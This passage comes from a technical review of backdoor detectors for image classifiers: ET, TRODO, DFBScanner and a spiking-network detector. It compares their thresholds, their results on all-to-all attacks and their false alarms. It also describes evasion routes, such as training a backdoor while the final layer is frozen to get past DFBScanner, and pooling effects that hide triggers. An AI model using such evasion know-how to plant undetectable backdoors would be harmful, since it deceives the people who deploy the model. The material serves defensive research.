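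In a clean model, the smallest change that flips the model's classification of one scan usually depends on details of that scan and fails on most others. In a backdoored model, the search may find the trigger, which works on nearly all of them. Several changes can be almost the same size, so Xiang and colleagues repeat each search from random starting points and count every scan that any of the resulting changes flips. They stop after four rounds in a row add no new scans.

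### Why the threshold is one half

Take two random images of the same class, X and Y. Each image's change may flip the other image (mutual transfer, with probability P_MT), neither may do so (no transfer, P_NT), or the transfer may work in one direction only. One-way transfers are equally likely to go from X to Y and from Y to X, so half of them count towards ET:

ET = P_MT + (1 − P_MT − P_NT) / 2 = 1/2 + (P_MT − P_NT) / 2

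ET therefore exceeds 1/2 exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. Two invented cases show the difference:

| Model | Mutual transfer | One-way transfer | No transfer | ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Backdoored | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Mutual transfer should be rare in a clean model. Suppose the search always finds the smallest change that flips an image. If X is farther from the decision boundary than Y, the change computed for X may flip Y, but the change for Y is too short to flip X. Mutual transfer therefore requires two images at exactly the same distance from the boundary, which almost never happens, so ET cannot exceed 1/2. Xiang and colleagues prove that P_MT approaches zero as the search becomes exact.

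However, their proof doesn't assume a clean model. A perfect search would also keep ET at or below 1/2 for a backdoored model, because even along the trigger's direction some images need a slightly larger change than others. The method works because real searches overshoot a little, so the same trigger can count as a near-smallest change for many images. Xiang and colleagues also prove that ET equals 1 if the trigger always works and is no larger than the search's margin of error. The usefulness of the 1/2 threshold therefore depends partly on the search.

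To test whether clean models have little transfer, Xiang and colleagues used one clean classifier for each of six datasets and 50 pairs of images per classifier. For most pairs, the smallest additive change that altered the classifier's predictions for both images was larger than the change needed for either image alone. This suggests that neither image's own change would have altered the prediction for the other.

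### Tests on two-class models

The main tests used two-class models made from six image datasets, with 20 clean images per class. In the table, an attacked model counts as detected only if the method identified every target class.

| Search | Attacked models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Additive triggers | 136 of 145 | 0 of 145 |
| Patches | 103 of 105 | 14 of 145 |

In 170 of the 250 attacked models, both classes were targets, each with its own trigger. The method detected 163 of these (96%), so it can find separate triggers even without a clean class for comparison.

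None of the models had a single trigger that swapped the two classes. The method should also detect such an attack, because each test uses images from only one source class, and the trigger would send all of them to the other class.

A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger would run both searches and get false alarms on about 10% of these clean models. All the false alarms came from the patch search. Xiang and colleagues suggest that some classes have features that fit into a small patch, so a patch computed for one image also works on others. These would be natural backdoors, which no threshold can separate from planted ones if both transfer equally well. The missed backdoors had a different cause. In one case the researchers examined, the search returned a pattern that looked nothing like the trigger.

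The method needs few images. With five per class, it still did fairly well on the CIFAR-10 models with additive triggers, and with two per class it detected about 80% of the attacks at a false alarm rate below 10%.

### Tests with more classes

For models with more than two classes, Xiang and colleagues test each class as a possible target, pooling the images from all the other classes. They flag the model if ET exceeds 1/2 for any target. The table shows the highest ET for each of 12 models. STL-10 has ten classes of photographs, which are larger than the images in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

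| Images | One trigger | Two triggers | Three triggers | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| STL-10 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.004 |

Each trigger sent images of all classes to its own target. The threshold of 1/2 separated the attacked models from the clean ones, though only narrowly for the STL-10 model with one trigger.

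A second experiment used 30 five-class models made from CIFAR-10. Ten had one trigger, ten had two and ten were clean. ET classified all 30 correctly. The statistical test from PT-RED, which assumes one target, detected all ten models with one trigger but none with two. An outlier test based on the MAD, as in Neural Cleanse, detected six of the models with one trigger and two of those with two, and flagged three clean models. All three methods used the same additive search, so ET's advantage came from how it used the search results.

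ET should work just as well when every class has its own trigger, because its calculation does not depend on the number of other targets. But in these multi-class tests, at most 40% of the classes (two of five) were targets, and none of the tests used an all-to-all attack.

### How pooling hides an all-to-all trigger

The pooling step creates the same problem as the search in Neural Cleanse. In a ten-class model, the test for "ship" uses images from the other nine classes, but an all-to-all trigger makes the model classify only one of those classes, say dogs, as ships.

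For the trigger to contribute to ET, the first image must be a dog, or the trigger won't be a short route to "ship". The second image must also be a dog, or the trigger won't turn it into a ship. Each has a probability of 1 / (K − 1) if the classes are equally common, so a perfectly reliable trigger contributes about

1 / (K − 1)²

With ten classes, the trigger contributes 1/81, or about 0.012, to the average ET. Suppose ordinary transfer gives a clean model an ET of 0.15, as in the invented example, and pairs of dogs have an ET of 0.90. The average then rises only from 0.15 to about 0.16. With three classes, the trigger contributes 0.25, which is still below the threshold. Pooling does no harm only in a two-class model, which has just one source class to pool.

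Using few images makes this worse. On CIFAR-100, Xiang and colleagues used one image per class, so no two images in the pool share a source class, and an all-to-all trigger would contribute nothing.

If n source classes share a target, the contribution is about (n / (K − 1))². In the CIFAR-10 attack that sends seven of the nine other classes to "dog" and three to "truck", the contribution is about 0.60 for "dog" and 0.11 for "truck". ET could therefore detect some two-target attacks that defeat Neural Cleanse, whose patch has to work on 99% of the images.

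### Keeping the source classes apart

One remedy is to estimate ET separately for each class pair. For dog to ship, the defender would compute the smallest change that makes the model classify each dog image as a ship, then apply that change to the other dog images. The trigger should then bring ET close to 1 for this pair, regardless of its effect on cat images.

Xiang and colleagues did not test this version, but its false alarm rate can be estimated from their two-class models. They trained a clean model for each of the 45 ways to choose two CIFAR-10 classes, which together cover all 90 ordered class pairs. The additive search flagged none of the models, but the patch search flagged six, so at least six of the 90 pairs exceeded the threshold. If pairs in a ten-class model behaved the same way, the patch version would flag nearly every clean model. This estimate is rough because a two-class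 model may have different weak points from a ten-class one.

A threshold that works for one test can cause false alarms when the defender applies it to every class pair. UMD avoids some of these by requiring several pairs to share a trigger. A pairwise version of ET could add the same requirement, but it would no longer treat each pair independently.

### Measuring confidence on unfamiliar images

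TRODO applies a threshold to the whole model, based on how easily the model becomes confident about images it should not recognise. Mirzaei and colleagues measure confidence as the highest probability the model gives to any class.

If the defender has some clean images, TRODO distorts them with rotations, elastic warping, and cutting and pasting until they no longer belong to any class. It then changes each distorted image in ten small steps, each of which raises the model's confidence, while keeping the total change below a limit. The score is the average rise:

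S = average of (confidence after the change − confidence before it)

For example, a clean model's confidence might rise from 0.12 to 0.55, giving S = 0.43, while a backdoored model's confidence rises from 0.12 to 0.90, giving S = 0.78.

The limit on the change and the threshold for S both come from a surrogate, a clean model with the same architecture that the defender trains on a public dataset. The limit is the smallest change that brings the surrogate's average confidence on distorted images to 0.5. To set the threshold, Mirzaei and colleagues fit a distribution to the rises in the surrogate's confidence and choose a level so that the largest of 50 such rises has a 95% chance of staying below it.

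The surrogate replaces the clean classes as the baseline, and it doesn't have to perform the same task as the suspect model. With ResNet-18, a widely used image network, the threshold barely changed across four public datasets, but it changed much more between architectures. On TRODO's logarithmic scale, it was 1.15 for ResNet-18 and 0.92 for a vision transformer, corresponding to average rises in confidence of about 0.68 and 0.60. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that each new architecture needs its own surrogate and tuning, which can take a long time.

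### TRODO's results on all-to-all models

TRODO was about three percentage points less accurate on all-to-all attacks than on all-to-one attacks. This small drop makes sense if an all-to-all model has to recognise both the trigger and the true class. A distorted image has no clear true class, so the trigger may raise the model's confidence less than in an all-to-one attack.

TRODO-Zero, the version for defenders without clean images, uses distorted images from Tiny-ImageNet instead. It was about eight to eleven percentage points less accurate, but it was equally accurate on both kinds of attack. It needs no training data but still needs a clean model as the surrogate.

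Mirzaei and colleagues also tested six older detectors besides Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and UMD. TABOR is a variant of Neural Cleanse that adds penalties to steer the search towards plausible triggers. FreeEagle and MM-BD check whether an artificial signal or input can raise any class's score unusually far. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five datasets. The last column covers models that the attacker also trained to resist adversarial examples.

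| Detector | All-to-one | All-to-all | All-to-all, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 63.1 | 30.4 | 29.3 |
| PT-RED | 52.0 | 31.8 | 27.1 |
| TABOR | 60.2 | 45.6 | 35.6 |
| MNTD | 58.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 |
| FreeEagle | 76.3 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| MM-BD | 79.3 | 48.7 | 37.2 |
| TRODO-Zero | 79.4 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| TRODO | 90.7 | 87.5 | 86.1 |

Some of these figures, like Neural Cleanse's score in the same comparison, are too low to be consistent with the test as described. Mirzaei and colleagues report that they held ABS's false alarm rate at 5%. At that rate, ABS would have an accuracy of 47.5% even if it missed every attack, but the table gives 30.4%. The size of TRODO's advantage over the older detectors is therefore uncertain.

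For linear and simplified two-layer networks with a single target, Mirzaei and colleagues prove that a backdoor makes a model more sensitive to small changes, and that the effect grows with the size of the trigger and the share of poisoned data. The proof doesn't cover all-to-all attacks, so the evidence that TRODO detects them is entirely experimental, and none of the experiments used separate triggers for different classes. In principle, though, any trigger that raises the model's confidence should be enough for detection.

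Other results suggest that accuracy depends on the defender's choices:

- **Source of unfamiliar images.** On CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was 96.8% with images from STL-10 but 78.7% with pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. On digit models the order reversed, with 70.9% for STL-10 and 94.6% for the clothing. Images that resemble the model's own task without belonging to it generally worked better.
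- **Confidence level for the surrogate.** Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 models from 91.0% to 81.0%, but at 0.7 accuracy was back up to 87.5%. The default of 0.5 gave the best result on four of the five datasets. There is no theoretical reason for this value, so it may work less well on new tasks.
- **Architecture.** With vision transformers, accuracy fell to 82.8% on all-to-one attacks and 81.9% on all-to-all attacks.

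The amount of poisoning had less effect. Lowering it from 10% of the training data to 1% reduced accuracy on all-to-one attacks from 90.7% to 88.8%. There are no matching figures for all-to-all attacks, which weaken more at low poisoning rates and may therefore be harder to detect.

TRODO was less dominant on the TrojAI models. K-Arm was more accurate in three of the five early rounds, and in round 11 TRODO scored only 61.3%.

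### Reading the final layer

DFBScanner, the detector from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examines only the final layer of the network, so it needs no images and no search. For each class, this layer multiplies the image's features by that class's weights and adds a constant, the bias. Training a network to give triggered images a high score for the target class often changes that class's weights or bias in unusual ways.

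The scanner computes up to 62 measures for each class, such as the average, spread and size of its weights, and combines a selection of them into one score per class. It then compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models of the same architecture, trained on the same dataset. It flags the model if the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 when they have the same proportions, falls below a threshold.

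The comparison with other models is what makes the method usable when every class is a target. In a test on 120 all-to-all models, the scanner flagged every one:

| Images | Network designs | Attacks per design | All-to-all models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 10 | 60 of 60 |
| Traffic signs | 6 | 10 | 60 of 60 |

The paper gives no false alarm rate for these results, but the thresholds were the same as in its main test, where the scanner flagged 7.1% of the clean CIFAR-10 models and 0.7% of the clean traffic-sign models. Those rates should apply here too, because the attack doesn't affect clean models.

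On CIFAR-10, the scanner did better on all-to-all attacks than on all-to-one attacks, of which it detected 90%. The difference was largest for a small network with six convolutional layers, for which the scanner flagged all ten all-to-all models but only 66% of the all-to-one models. The scanner may have more to detect when an attack alters the weights of every class. Berta and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared models' outputs with those of reference models.

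However, cosine similarity does not change when an attack raises every class's score by the same proportion. Suppose the average clean scores for four classes are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. If an attack raises them all by half, to 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.75, the similarity is still 1. If the scores become 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, it drops to about 0.95. The scanner can therefore detect an all-to-all attack only if the attack changes the classes' scores by different proportions. The 120 models evidently met this condition, but an attacker might be able to even out the changes.

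An attacker can evade the scanner more easily by training a clean model, freezing its final layer, and then training the backdoor into the earlier layers. This attack lowered the detection rate to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. It also reduced clean accuracy by two to three percentage points and attack success by eight to nine points.

The paper does not test a model with several triggers, each with its own target class. The scanner might detect these triggers because each one could make its target class's weights unusual, but this is a guess.

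### A significance level is not a fixed threshold

Some detectors, such as the one in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, seem to use a fixed threshold but still rely on clean classes. For each class, this detector generates an artificial input that maximises the margin between that class and the runner-up. It measures the margin by membrane potential, the charge a spiking neuron builds up before it sends a pulse.

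The detector sets aside the class with the largest margin and fits a probability distribution to the margins of the other classes. It then calculates how likely such a large margin would be if the class were clean, and flags the model if the probability is below 5%. The 5% threshold is fixed, but the distribution comes from the other classes in the same model. If those classes are also targets, their large margins make the largest one look normal.

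In tests on three datasets, the method detected 88 of 90 attacked models and flagged four of 30 clean ones. Each attack had a single target. For all-to-all attacks, the paper offers only "indicative solutions" that require additional information.

The method adapts MM-BD, which computes similar margins for ordinary networks. In the comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues, MM-BD's accuracy dropped from 79.3% on all-to-one attacks to 48.7% on all-to-all attacks. The exact figures are uncertain, but accuracy should drop because MM-BD relies on clean classes.

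A defender could instead compare the suspect model's margins with those of clean models. But membrane potentials vary between models and datasets, which is why the spiking detector compares classes. The clean models would probably have to match the suspect model's task and design.

Class subspace orthogonalisation, a 2025 method from *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, could make a fixed threshold easier to set. While a detector searches for an input that gives a class an extreme score, the method suppresses the features that the class's ordinary images share. The search can then do little to raise a clean class's score, but a trigger can still raise the score of its target class. If clean classes in different models end up with similarly low scores, a fixed threshold might separate them from target classes. Results for attacks with a single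 target class don't show whether this also works when every class is a target.

### The price of a fixed threshold

A threshold from theory takes the least work to set because the defender needs no reference models, but it is reliable only if its assumptions hold. ET assumes that the smallest change for one image rarely works on another, and the 14 false alarms from its patch search show that this is not always true.

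Clean models can provide a threshold without such an assumption, but one model may not be enough. TRODO's surrogate shows how much the rise in confidence varies between images, but not between clean models trained from different random starting points. In the tests of DFBScanner, a competing detector called BARBIE, which also sets its limits using clean models, flagged 59% of the clean models. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* suggests that the likely reason is the variety of random starting points.

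DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose its measures and thresholds, or about nine clean and 48 backdoored models for each combination of network and dataset. Its false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2.4% to 7.1%, depending on which backdoored models were used to choose them. A company that checks thousands of models of the same few designs could manage this preparation, but someone who has downloaded a single model probably could not.

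A defender with many similar models can compare them with each other. In one experiment, DFBScanner received groups of unlabelled models, with every model in a group sharing the same design. Each group contained 21 clean CIFAR-10 models or 25 clean traffic-sign models, plus one to three backdoored models. DFBScanner caught 69 of the 72 backdoored models on these two datasets and raised at most one false alarm per test. The comparison relies on most of the models being clean, much as the outlier test in Neural Cleanse relies on most of the classes being clean. An attacker therefore can't defeat it by targeting every class, but could do so by supplying most of the models.

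Domain knowledge can also provide a threshold. An operator of self-driving cars might decide that no sticker covering less than 1% of a stop sign should make the model classify it as a speed-limit sign. With a search for each class pair, this rule could catch both separate triggers and an all-to-all trigger, if they are small enough. It would also reject clean models with natural backdoors of that size. That may be the right decision for this operator, because a sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign is dangerous whether or not anyone planted the weakness. The rule is less useful for finding out whether a supplier has tampered with the model.
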